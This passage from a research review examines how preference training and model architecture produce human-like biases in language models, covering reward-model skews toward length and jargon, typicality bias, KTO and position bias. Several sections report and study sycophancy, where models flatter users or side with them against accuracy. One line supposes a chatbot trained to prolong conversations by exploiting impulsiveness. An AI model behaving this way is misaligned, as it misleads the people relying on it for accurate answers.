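These figures describe the end point of training, which real runs may not reach because they stop after a limited number of steps. Only the ratio of the reward gap to β matters, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty.

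*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) extends the argument to answers that differ in many ways at once. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy. To a first approximation, training increases agreement with a user's belief when agreeing answers earn more reward on average than the model's other answers. If the model starts by agreeing with probability p, that probability changes by about p(1 − p) × gap / β, where the gap is the difference in average reward. With the numbers from the length example and β = 1, this is 0.25 × 0.405, or 10 percentage points, which matches the first row of the table. In the paper's computational experiments, such gaps were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration tested. A gap can arise even if raters don't like agreement for its own sake, because users are often right and answers that agree with them are then better.

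### Length, lists and jargon

The formula needs a measured preference as input. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured annotators' preferences in 2,500 comparisons from the training data for four reward models. Annotators chose the answer with list formatting 65.5% of the time when only one answer had it, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one used it. With β = 0.1, the Bradley–Terry calculation would turn even the preference for jargon into an 85% share. But answers with jargon may also have been better in other respects, so annotators may not have been rewarding the jargon itself.

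Bharadwaj and colleagues isolated individual features of answers by having a language model rewrite them to strengthen one feature and keep the rest the same. They then rewrote each result back to a plain version, so that both answers in a pair had been rewritten. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The preference models chose the list-formatted version 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. Averaged over five features (length, lists, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy), the correlation between a feature's strength and the choices made was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model.

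The average combines two different patterns. On lists, the reward models preferred the altered version about as often as people did, so they had learned the raters' preference without exaggerating it. On jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs, favoring features that people did not prefer once they were isolated. The reward models probably learned to favor jargon because it had accompanied qualities that raters liked in the training data. That would be an error in learning from the labels, and it could happen even if the raters had no bias.

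### Agreement with the user

The evidence that raters reward sycophancy is less consistent. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons released by the AI company Anthropic. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, and raters sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten pairs, however, people chose the sycophantic version only about half the time. Those rewrites were blatant (one included the line "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!"), and the judges were not the people being flattered.

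*Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises experiments that Myra Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026, in which sycophantic answers increased users' trust in the model and their preference for it. Ratings from users in conversation could therefore favour sycophancy more than ratings from hired annotators, who are not the people being flattered.

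AI raters could be worse than human ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave their pairs to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and these commercial models chose the sycophantic version roughly 75–85% of the time. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (*From Constitutions to Control*, 2026) found a similar leaning in one of three open models. They asked each model to rank answers according to Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. The reward fitted to the rankings from Google's Gemma 3 12B still gave sycophancy a positive weight. The weight was near zero for Alibaba's Qwen3 14B and negative for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B.

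Finished models accommodate users much more than people do. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites a comparison of 11 models with human advisers, in which the models protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more often. In 48% of moral conflicts, the models approved of whichever side the user took. The paper also cites tests of 17 models in which training towards human preferences increased sycophancy, while larger size and training in reasoning made models more resistant to it. These results fit the view that human labels and ratings teach the bias, but a finished model's behaviour doesn't show how much of its extra sycophancy came from raters.

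### Familiar wording

Raters may also prefer typical text, which a language model can easily predict. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that annotators tend to favour answers that an untuned model rates as more probable, even when the answers are equally correct. A reward model that captured these preferences perfectly would keep the bias, and collecting more comparisons would not remove it.

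Typicality bias has an unusual consequence. Suppose the reward contains a bonus of α times the logarithm of an answer's starting probability. With α = 0.1, an answer ten times as likely as its rival earns an extra 0.23, and raters choose it 56% of the time when the two are otherwise equal. Putting this bonus into the formula for the trained model gives

new probability ∝ (starting probability)^(1 + α/β)

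If β is also 0.1, the exponent is 2, which has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of 0.5. An error that the starting model makes 60% of the time would then occur 69% of the time. Raters who like familiar wording could strengthen any error that is common in the pretraining text, even if they don't prefer the error itself.

Models' output becomes less varied after training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports work by Liu, which found that the loss occurred in the preference stage. Training on example answers preserved diversity, but direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from comparisons without a reward model, reduced it. For 40–79% of the questions in the TruthfulQA benchmark, the answers then all had the same meaning. Raters are not responsible for all such repetition, though. Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's frequent writing about lighthouses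 and men called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

When AI models rate text, their preference for predictable writing may not come from labels at all. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) compares models before and after post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. Post-training made the models' own writing more predictable but hardly changed how much they favoured predictable writing as judges. Any such preference must therefore have largely formed during pretraining.

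### Why removing one skew can strengthen another

One remedy is to subtract the unwanted feature from the reward, but this can shift the bias to other features. A reward model usually gives higher scores for several features besides quality, and these tend to occur together. If one no longer raises the score, the model being trained can still raise its score through the others. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution.

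They demonstrated it by training Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, with a penalty on long answers. The penalty subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens, with four training runs at each level. As it rose, the averages changed as follows:

| Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Length of answer (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
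| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, did not change, and the rate at which the model gave in to users' opinions showed no statistically significant change. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a penalty on length makes the model drop hedges such as "this may depend on", because hedges use tokens and reward models score confident answers higher. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the damage. However, stated confidence rose only slightly, and much of the lost accuracy could be a direct effect of shorter answers.

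Developers can easily miss a substitution because they usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, whereas the language model trained on it produces new ones. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published correction for length bias on five reward models. The correction appeared to work across all the answers in one benchmark, where the average correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same question, four of the five models now favoured shorter answers, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before the correction. None of the 30 published remedies that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out substitution.

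Length and sycophancy are also linked. Eight models gave 14,375 answers to people whom other Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and the answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A penalty on length could therefore favour sycophantic answers, although it had no clear effect on sycophancy in the training experiment.

### Rubrics, sign constraints and the search for biased labels

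Other remedies restrict what a reward model can learn from a biased label. Gaebler and colleagues replaced the usual neural network with a rubric. They turned Claude's constitution into 329 separately scored behaviours, used 89 of them, and defined the reward as a weighted sum of the scores. Anyone can read the weights, and reading them revealed a positive weight on sycophancy in Gemma's reward.

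Gaebler and colleagues tested the correction with a form of the paired-prompt test. A model rated the same poem, mathematical solution or argument twice, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. The difference between the two ratings measured sycophancy. Increasing the penalty on sycophancy reduced the difference substantially in all three models. The effect carried over to arguments, which they had left out of training. The user's opinion still affected the ratings somewhat, partly because the AI graders scored sycophancy imprecisely.

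Gaebler and colleagues' second experiment is the most direct test of the label account in a language model. The task was to recommend one of two jobs to a person whose name and pronouns suggested a gender. They took preference labels for these recommendations and flipped a growing share of them towards the gender stereotype. Models trained with ordinary neural reward models gave more stereotyped advice as the share grew, and the bias spread to film recommendations, which were not part of the training. Only the labels differed, so they caused the change. Models trained with the rubric hardly changed their advice. The rubric measures whether a model treats men and women differently but not which of them it favours, so its weights cannot directly reward the stereotype.

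A sign constraint goes further by forbidding a positive weight on any undesirable behaviour or a negative weight on any desirable one. It would have ruled out Gemma's reward for sycophancy. In the job experiment it made little difference, because the unconstrained rubric already blocked most of the bias. With either kind of rubric, training could still exploit a behaviour that the rubric omits. The experiments did little to test this, since the models learned from the best of a fixed set of answers and did not search for new ways to score highly.

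Bharadwaj and colleagues kept the neural reward model and added corrective examples, in which the rejected answer had been rewritten to contain the unwanted feature. Average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness but rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Before the change, the reward models had already chosen sycophantic answers less often than people did.

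Developers can also look for the biased labels. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) estimated how a reward model's error on a small, trusted set of comparisons would change if one training label counted for slightly more. Labels that increase the error are suspect. They planted biased labels among 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's data and ranked all the labels by how suspect they were. A planted label ranked above an ordinary one 80% of the time for length bias and 71% for sycophancy bias, where chance would give 50%.

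Min and colleagues then applied the method to the original data, looking for labels that favoured long answers. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspect labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. The reviewers judged 38 of the suspect labels to be correct, so reversing them all automatically would introduce new errors. The method depends on trusted comparisons that already reflect the right standard. When these came from a different dataset, the 80% fell to 62%. Min and colleagues measured how corrected labels affected reward models, but not how much they would change a language model's own biases.

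### Cognitive biases and rating habits

Only some of these skews are cognitive biases. The tendency to see faces as sad is one, because every array of faces had a right answer and the network made the same error as the people who labelled its data. Choosing a longer answer on the assumption that it is more informative is another, when the extra length adds nothing. It is a heuristic of the kind Tversky and Kahneman described.

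Liking lists is a matter of taste, and so is preferring familiar wording when two answers are equally correct, though it would be an error if raters took familiarity as a sign of truth. Whether preferring sycophantic answers is an error depends on who is rating. A user who prefers agreement to a correct answer shows a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour whatever supports one's existing view. A hired annotator who prefers an answer that agrees with somebody else may only be rewarding politeness.

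Biased raters may teach a model something other than their bias. If raters enjoy agreement, the model learns to agree with people, but that doesn't mean it enjoys agreement. If raters mistake length for quality, the model learns to write at length, and it makes their mistake only if it is later used as a judge. The faces example remains the clearest case of bias passing from people to a model.

Raters who read a prompt containing an irrelevant number could plausibly prefer the answer closer to it, and their labels could then pass anchoring on to the model. People who write sample answers could be anchored in the same way. But these studies of ratings measured other things, mostly length, format and tone. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes preference training as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. The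 evidence that preference training changes how models write is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it causes anchoring or other classic errors of judgement.

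## The view that objective functions build the bias in

When a training objective treats every choice as evidence of what the person wanted, the system can learn the wrong preferences even from labels that record those choices accurately. People who act on impulse often choose things that, on reflection, they do not want.

### Reading a preference from a biased choice

The hyperbolic chooser from the first section shows the problem. Asked today, this person would rather have 110 on day 31 than 100 on day 30. When day 30 comes, they take the 100. Suppose a program observes both decisions and tries to work out what the person values, assuming exponential discounting with a daily factor δ:

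- Planning to wait for the 110 requires 110 × δ^31 > 100 × δ^30, so δ must be above 0.909.
- Taking the 100 on day 30 requires 100 > 110 × δ, so δ must be below 0.909.

No value of δ fits both decisions, so the program can either dismiss one as noise or change its estimate of what the person values. With δ fixed at 0.95, the 110 is worth 104.5 on day 30, so the program can explain the choice of 100 by assuming that the person gets extra pleasure, worth more than 4.5, from being paid at once. An assistant that acted on this estimate would arrange immediate payments for someone who, asked in advance, would rather wait. Since the data contain no mistakes, the error comes from the assumption that links choices to values.

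Programs of this kind usually allow for mistakes by assuming noisy rationality, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(α × value) and a larger α means fewer mistakes. This accounts for random errors but not systematic ones. In the example, noisy rationality can never give both decisions a probability above one half, because whichever payment is worth more on day 30 is also worth more today. The Bradley–Terry formula behind reward models makes the same assumption, with two options and α = 1. A reward model therefore also treats a consistent error by raters as something they value.

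### Modelling the bias

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a reward function, a numerical description of what someone wants, from their behaviour. One way to avoid mistaking a bias for a preference is to include the bias in the model of the person. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs. Their simulated people walk through a small grid of streets to find lunch. A "naive" discounter sets off for a vegetarian café without foreseeing the temptation of a doughnut shop on the way, and gives in when passing it. A "sophisticated" discounter foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

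Their program compares many possible people with different tastes, beliefs, discount rates and levels of noise, and uses Bayes' rule to infer which of them probably took the observed route. In one test, the same person ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. The program put the probability that the person preferred the café at 0.59, because temptation explained the two doughnut lunches, while someone who wanted doughnuts had little reason to take the detour on the way to the café. A version without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise.

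Evans and colleagues checked these conclusions by showing the same three walks to 50 people, and 54% thought the person preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so this result is hardly distinguishable from an even split. In another experiment, 120 participants who already knew that the person liked the café rated temptation as the best explanation for the person ending up at the doughnut shop. People do consider bias when they interpret behaviour, but their agreement with the program doesn't prove that either is right.

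### Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from errors

Evans and colleagues chose in advance which biases to consider. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a program could do without such choices, and showed that it could not. They describe a person as a pair: a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour p(R) and has to recover both parts. Many pairs explain the hyperbolic chooser's behaviour equally well:

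| How the person decides | What the person values |
|---|---|
| Discounts hyperbolically and picks the best option | Money |
| Discounts hyperbolically and picks the worst option | Being without money |
| Follows a fixed script, whatever the rewards | Nothing |
| Picks whatever is most rewarding at that moment | Doing exactly what they do |

More observation cannot distinguish the four pairs, since they all predict the same behaviour in every situation. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour if it is paired with a planner that ignores rewards and produces that behaviour. Whatever an assistant does based on its estimate of the reward function, some compatible reward function makes the resulting loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

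When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. Any pair that explains the behaviour must contain enough information to generate it. The script and the person who values exactly what they do need little more than that, so they are among the simplest explanations. The explanation people would accept needs more, because it has to specify which actions are errors and how large each error is, including details such as why anchoring affects what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Simplicity also can't rule out the person who always picks the worst option, because that pair differs from the sensible one by only two minus signs.

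Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex, which they support with arguments but do not prove. The measure of simplicity also depends on the programming language, although they argue that any reasonable language gives similar results. One objection is that people judge one another's preferences and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that behaviour alone cannot supply them. An objective that learns from choices needs such assumptions too. For example, treating every choice as a preference assumes that people never err.

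### Learning the bias from data

A weaker assumption might be enough to infer rewards from biased behaviour. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to imitate how a person plans, then searched for the rewards that would make this network produce the observed behaviour. They assumed that a person has the same biases across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the rewards in some tasks were known or that the person was close to rational. In the second case, they started training from a network that imitated a perfect planner.

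They tested this on 12 kinds of simulated people in grid mazes, including hyperbolic discounters and overconfident planners, half of whom also made random slips. The score is the reward earned by acting on the inferred values, as a percentage of the maximum:

| Method | Average of all 12 | Naive hyperbolic discounter with random slips |
|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect rationality | 67.0% | 52.8% |
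| Assume noisy rationality | 79.7% | 77.3% |
| Learn the bias from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 98.5% |
| Learn bias and rewards together, starting near rationality | 86.4% | 75.8% |
| Learn bias and rewards together from scratch | 2.6% | 2.6% |

Learning the bias worked better on average than either fixed assumption. The method that started from scratch was the best at predicting people's moves in new mazes, reaching 72% for a perfectly rational person when no other method exceeded 64%, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. This is a practical case of the Armstrong–Mindermann result. Good predictions are therefore not evidence that a system has correctly inferred what people want.

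The neural network was also an imprecise planner. For a perfectly rational person, an exact planner scored 98.1%, and the network that had learned from known rewards scored 86.9%. For a naive hyperbolic discounter who made no random slips, the exact planner scored 96.1% without modelling the bias, and the learned model scored 91.1%. But the exact planner's score fell to 8.7% when an otherwise rational person made random slips. Shah and colleagues concluded that approximate planning reduced performance more than learning the bias improved it, at least with the planners available in 2019.

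### When irrational behaviour reveals more

Biased behaviour can be more informative than rational behaviour if the observer knows the bias. Suppose an observer wants to know how much more someone values a later reward than one available a day sooner. If an exponential discounter with δ = 0.95 always waits, the observer learns only that the later reward is worth at least 1.05 times as much. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.2 might take the sooner reward when it is four days away but wait when it is six days away. An observer who knows k can calculate from this switch that the later reward is worth between 1.09 and 1.11 times as much.

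In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found the same effect in simulations of several biases. In one, a car has to merge into traffic. A driver who plans far ahead merges in the same way whether or not they care about speed. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed goes off the road to overtake, so the manoeuvre reveals the preference. An observer had to infer which of four possible reward functions the driver had, and guessing would give an average log loss of ln 4, or 1.386. Watching the far-sighted driver reduced the loss only to 1.383. Watching the short-sighted driver reduced it to 0.690, about what it would be if the observer had narrowed the four possibilities to two.

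The advantage disappears when the observer has the wrong model of the person. In the same simulations, assuming that someone with a systematic bias was noisily rational could give worse estimates than ignoring their behaviour. A model with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength usually still did better than noisy rationality. Loss aversion was the only bias that never made behaviour more informative in the randomly generated environments. Chan and colleagues used no human participants because nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check the estimates against it.

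### Engagement as an objective

Online platforms make large-scale use of the assumption that choice reveals preference when they select content to maximise clicks or time spent. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a party host who sees an empty bowl of crisps and refills it, although the guest who emptied it hoped the host would take it away.

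In their model, an impulsive self and a reflective self share control of each user. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. Until it has had enough, each item gives it an average value v, and the time spent on any item costs W, the value of doing something else. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self, which then moves on to the next one whether or not the reflective self wants to stop. The expected results of a visit are

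items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The benefit is that of the reflective self, whose preferences Kleinberg and colleagues treat as the person's real ones. Take q = 0.9, v = 1.4 and W = 1, and let the platform make its content steadily more tempting:

| Chance that an item appeals to impulse (p) | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
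| 0.5 | 11 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the user stops visiting) | 0 |

Viewing peaks exactly where the user gains nothing, and Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this holds for any starting values when only p changes. A platform that measured viewing would see steady improvement until the user suddenly quit. It could also reach 14 items per visit by holding the reflective self's interest for longer, without any impulsive viewing, for a net benefit of 5.6. The platform could not tell the two cases apart from session length alone. However, if tempting content is also more valuable to the reflective self, the benefit can rise before it falls.

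The platform in this model wants to help its users and has perfect records of what they do, so the harm comes entirely from its objective. The field evidence is weaker, because the experiments Kleinberg and colleagues cite removed social media altogether and did not compare one ranking objective with another. In those experiments, published by Tromholt in 2016 and by Allcott and colleagues in 2022, people who stayed off social media were no less happy, and some were happier. The happier participants also conflict with the model, in which users stop visiting as soon as they expect a visit to leave them worse off, so nobody should gain from being kept away. Real users may be worse at predicting their own behaviour than the model assumes.

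Developers who trained a chatbot to prolong conversations would face the same difficulty. As with raters who enjoy agreement, the system would learn to cater to users' impulsiveness without becoming impulsive itself.

### A loss function borrowed from prospect theory

Some designers copy human biases into an objective deliberately. Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky developed to describe how people choose between gambles, holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that losses count for more. Its value function is

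v(z) = (z − z₀)^0.88 for gains, and −2.25 × (z₀ − z)^0.88 for losses

where z₀ is the reference point and the numbers are typical of the people tested. Gaining 100 has a value of about 58 and losing 100 a value of about −129, so most people would refuse to bet 100 on a coin toss.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, used this idea to design a method of preference training, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization. It needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each answer, not a comparison between two answers. Let r be the logarithm of how much more likely the model has become to give an answer since training began. The reference point z₀ is an estimate of the model's overall drift from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. With σ as the logistic function from the previous section, training maximises

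λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀)) for desirable answers, and λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r)) for undesirable ones

The curve is steepest at the reference point and flattens on both sides. With β = 0.1, an answer 50 units from the reference point has less than 3% as much influence on training as one at it. KTO therefore largely ignores answers whose labels are very easy or very hard for the model to fit. This protects training from wrong labels but can also keep the model from learning difficult examples.

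The weights λ_D and λ_U control loss aversion, and by default both equal 1, so the standard version of KTO has none. Ethayarajh and colleagues varied the objective while training one model on the same set of preference data, with these scores on school mathematics (GSM8K) and a set of difficult reasoning tasks (BBH):

| Objective | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | 40.0 | 44.1 |
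| KTO, equal weights | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, undesirable answers count double | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| KTO, desirable answers count double | 43.0 | 45.3 |
| KTO, no reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO, with DPO's value curve | 42.5 | 43.2 |

Counting undesirable answers double, the setting closest to human loss aversion, lowered both scores. Except for tasks such as preventing toxic output, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving desirable answers between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones, the opposite of the human pattern. KTO matched or beat DPO across models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, but loss aversion cannot explain that result because the version of KTO that achieved it had none.

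Ethayarajh and colleagues also argue that DPO works well partly because human biases were unintentionally built into it. Its value curve, log σ, does resemble loss aversion. Starting from zero, moving 2 units in the right direction gains 0.57, while moving 2 units in the wrong direction loses 1.43. But this shape follows from fitting the Bradley–Terry formula by maximum likelihood, and any learner using that formula would have it, whoever supplied the labels. In the table, this shape appears to have been a disadvantage, since KTO scored about 10 points lower on both tests when it used DPO's curve.

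These experiments changed the objective and kept the data the same, as a test of the objective account requires. But they measured the quality of the models' answers, not whether the models became loss-averse in their own choices. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that a value function for monetary gambles almost certainly differs from how people judge text.

KTO is still used. *MR-Align* (2025) adapts it to make reasoning models more factual, and *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) includes it among the standard methods it compares. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes KTO's losses as asymmetric, reflecting loss aversion. But *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) sets both weights to 1, so its version of KTO does not include loss aversion.

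### Discount factors and self-play

An objective can also produce behaviour that looks like a human bias when its designer had no such bias in mind. In reinforcement learning, an agent usually maximises a discounted sum of rewards:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The designer chooses γ, a number below 1 that keeps an infinite sum of rewards finite. With γ = 0.99, which Chan and colleagues used in their random environments, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% as much as an immediate one. With γ = 0.9, it counts for less than 0.003%, and the agent would take 100 now over 110 one step later. This agent is impatient, but it never reverses its plans. Shah and colleagues note that this holds for any agent that maximises a discounted sum. The agent is therefore unbiased by the standard of consistency, and its impatience comes from the designer's choice of γ, not from human data.

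Zero-sum behaviour can arise in a similar way. In self-play, an agent learns by competing against copies of itself. An objective that counts one side's gain as the other's loss suits chess, but not a trade that benefits both sides. In the bicycle example from the first section, the seller values the bicycle at 80 and the buyer values it at 120. At a price of 95, the seller gains 15 and the buyer gains 25. A selling agent trained to maximise its own gain minus the buyer's would score −10 for this sale and 0 for walking away, so it would refuse a deal that benefits it.

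Some methods of preference training also use a zero-sum game. Ethayarajh and colleagues list several from 2023 and 2024 in which two versions of a language model compete to produce the answers a rater would prefer. Only the comparison between answers is zero-sum, so a model could win with an answer that explains how both sides gain from a trade.

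## The view that the resemblance is not inheritance

A language model can make the same mistake as a person without having learned it from people. Text prediction and the transformer architecture produce errors, and some of these resemble human biases. In other cases, the model's answer is reasonable but the researchers compared it with the wrong standard, or the test created an effect that has little to do with judgement.

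### Likely text and single right answers

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so decoding it doesn't require guessing what the writer meant. McCoy, Yao and colleagues nevertheless predicted in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that language models would decode likely sentences better than unlikely ones. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of messages that were ordinary sentences and 13% of those that were improbable strings of words.

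The prediction comes from Bayes' rule. A model that picks the most probable output for a given input is maximising

P(input | output) × P(output)

Only one message fits a given cipher text, so the first factor should determine the answer. But a network estimates this factor imperfectly and gives wrong messages some probability, so the second factor, how common the output is as text, also affects its choice. Suppose the network's estimate of the first factor is 20 times as high for the correct message as for a wrong one. If the two messages are equally common as text, the network gives the correct one a probability of 95%. If the wrong one is 100 times as common, this falls to 17%. A more accurate network, whose estimate is 10,000 times as high for the correct message, would still give it 99% in that case.

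GPT-4's mistakes included changing the invented name "Annathon" to "Annabeth". McCoy and colleagues made sentences less likely by swapping in improbable words of the same length and then shuffling the word order. They also found that GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 words correctly, so it had access to the letters. Other tasks gave similar results. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% when it was not. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 counted letters correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29, which appears less often in text.

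Models learn the frequencies, but not the errors, from human writing. Writers mention 30 more often than 29 without miscounting anything, so a model that answers 30 when the count is 29 has not inherited the mistake from them. Belief bias could have a similar origin if models expect believable conclusions simply because most text is believable. The preferences also vary between models. In the cipher test by Cheng and colleagues, each model favoured a different set of shifts.

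Training in reasoning reduces these errors, but OpenAI's o1, one of the first reasoning models, still made them. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, found that o1's accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. o1 was far more accurate than GPT-4, but its gap between the most and least likely messages was wider, at 45 points compared with 38. o1 also wrote longer chains of thought when the answer was unlikely.

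Earlier models had done much worse on rare versions of a task, such as sorting words into reverse alphabetical order, than on common ones. This difference mostly disappeared in o1 but returned when McCoy and colleagues made the sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i". Even where accuracy was equal, the rare version could take more computation. o1 formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost perfectly, but used far more tokens than it did for first letters.

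*CipherBank* (2025) reports that all the models it tested, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, often made errors on names in two harder ciphers. Names are hard to guess from context, so we would expect these errors under the Bayesian argument. The argument also implies that the effect should shrink as models decode more reliably, and we cannot tell from 2024 and 2025 results how much of it remains in current models.

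### Order effects from the architecture

The order of information in a prompt can affect a transformer's answer because of how attention works. In each layer, attention updates the representation of every token by mixing in information from other tokens. A causal mask limits each token to itself and earlier tokens, because the model has to predict later ones during pretraining. Early tokens therefore influence later ones both directly and through the tokens in between.

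A prompt of three tokens shows how this builds up. If every token gives equal weight to all the tokens it can see, the third token's representation is made up as follows:

| Layers | From the first token | From the second | From the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 61.1% | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 78.7% | 17.6% | 3.7% |

After one layer, half of the second token's representation comes from the first token, so attending to the second token in the next layer brings in more of the first. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives the same effect for long prompts from averaging alone, before any training. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved more generally that in a network built only from causal attention, with bounded weights, the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added.

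Real models have features that counteract this. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) proves that residual connections, which carry each token's own representation from layer to layer, shift influence towards recent tokens. Many ways of encoding position do the same by reducing attention to distant tokens.

Wu and colleagues also trained small attention networks on artificial data in which the useful item was equally likely to appear in any position. They then tested them on pairs of sequences that contained the same items in a different order. The networks retrieved information better from early positions, and more layers made the difference larger. Neither human text nor a pattern in the data could have caused this. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) provides further evidence from a trained language model. Blocking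 some tokens' access to earlier ones greatly changed the model's internal record of their position, whereas changing their position numbers had little effect.

However, the order effect that most resembles human memory did depend on the data. People recall the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, and language models often make poor use of information in the middle of a long prompt. The architecture explains a preference for early information, but Wu and colleagues' networks showed the full U-shaped pattern only when the training data favoured both the first and last positions.

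A preference for early tokens could also strengthen anchoring. In the budget item from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, the question about 87% comes first. If position contributes to the effect, moving the question to the end of the prompt should change the bias score.

### Shortcuts from limited computation

People and machines might also arrive at the same heuristic because neither can compute the ideal answer. This idea is known as resource rationality, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020 as a way of analysing the mind. In their account, a good strategy makes the best use of limited time and computing power. Ku and colleagues recommend applying the approach to language models by comparing a model's answers with the ideal ones and using the differences to work out what procedure the model follows.

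Anchoring is one example. People asked when George Washington was first elected president may start from 1776, the year of American independence, and adjust upwards. A typical answer is 1786.5; the correct one is 1789. Suppose each adjustment closes 20% of the remaining gap and is worth the effort only if it brings the estimate at least half a year closer. The first adjustment gains 2.6 years, the eighth 0.55 and the ninth 0.44, so the person stops after eight, at about 1786.8. If each adjustment had to gain at least a full year, the person would stop after five, at about 1784.7. A program with the same trade-off between effort and accuracy would stop in the same place without having seen any human estimates.

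Some of GPT-4's errors fit this account. Ku and colleagues report that its probability judgements break the rules of probability in much the same way as people's. For example, the probabilities it gives for an event happening and not happening do not reliably add up to 1. When people or GPT-4 are asked the same question repeatedly, their answers vary most for events of middling probability. Estimating a probability p from n imagined cases would produce this pattern, because the estimate's variance is p(1 − p)/n, which is highest at p = 0.5. But answers near 0 or 1 have less room to vary however they are produced, so the pattern is weak evidence that a model estimates probabilities this way.

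More computation should reduce errors of this kind. The models that Ku and colleagues discuss made almost fully rational choices between gambles when they used a chain of thought, but without one their choices were noisy and sometimes did not depend on the probabilities. The text account can also explain this, since working through a problem step by step resembles careful writing.

Another weakness of the analogy with people is that models have different limits, which need not lead to the same shortcuts. A person can stop thinking when more effort isn't worthwhile, but a standard transformer does about the same amount of computation for every token, however hard the question, and the usual pretraining loss does not penalise computation.

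### Alleged biases that may be reasonable

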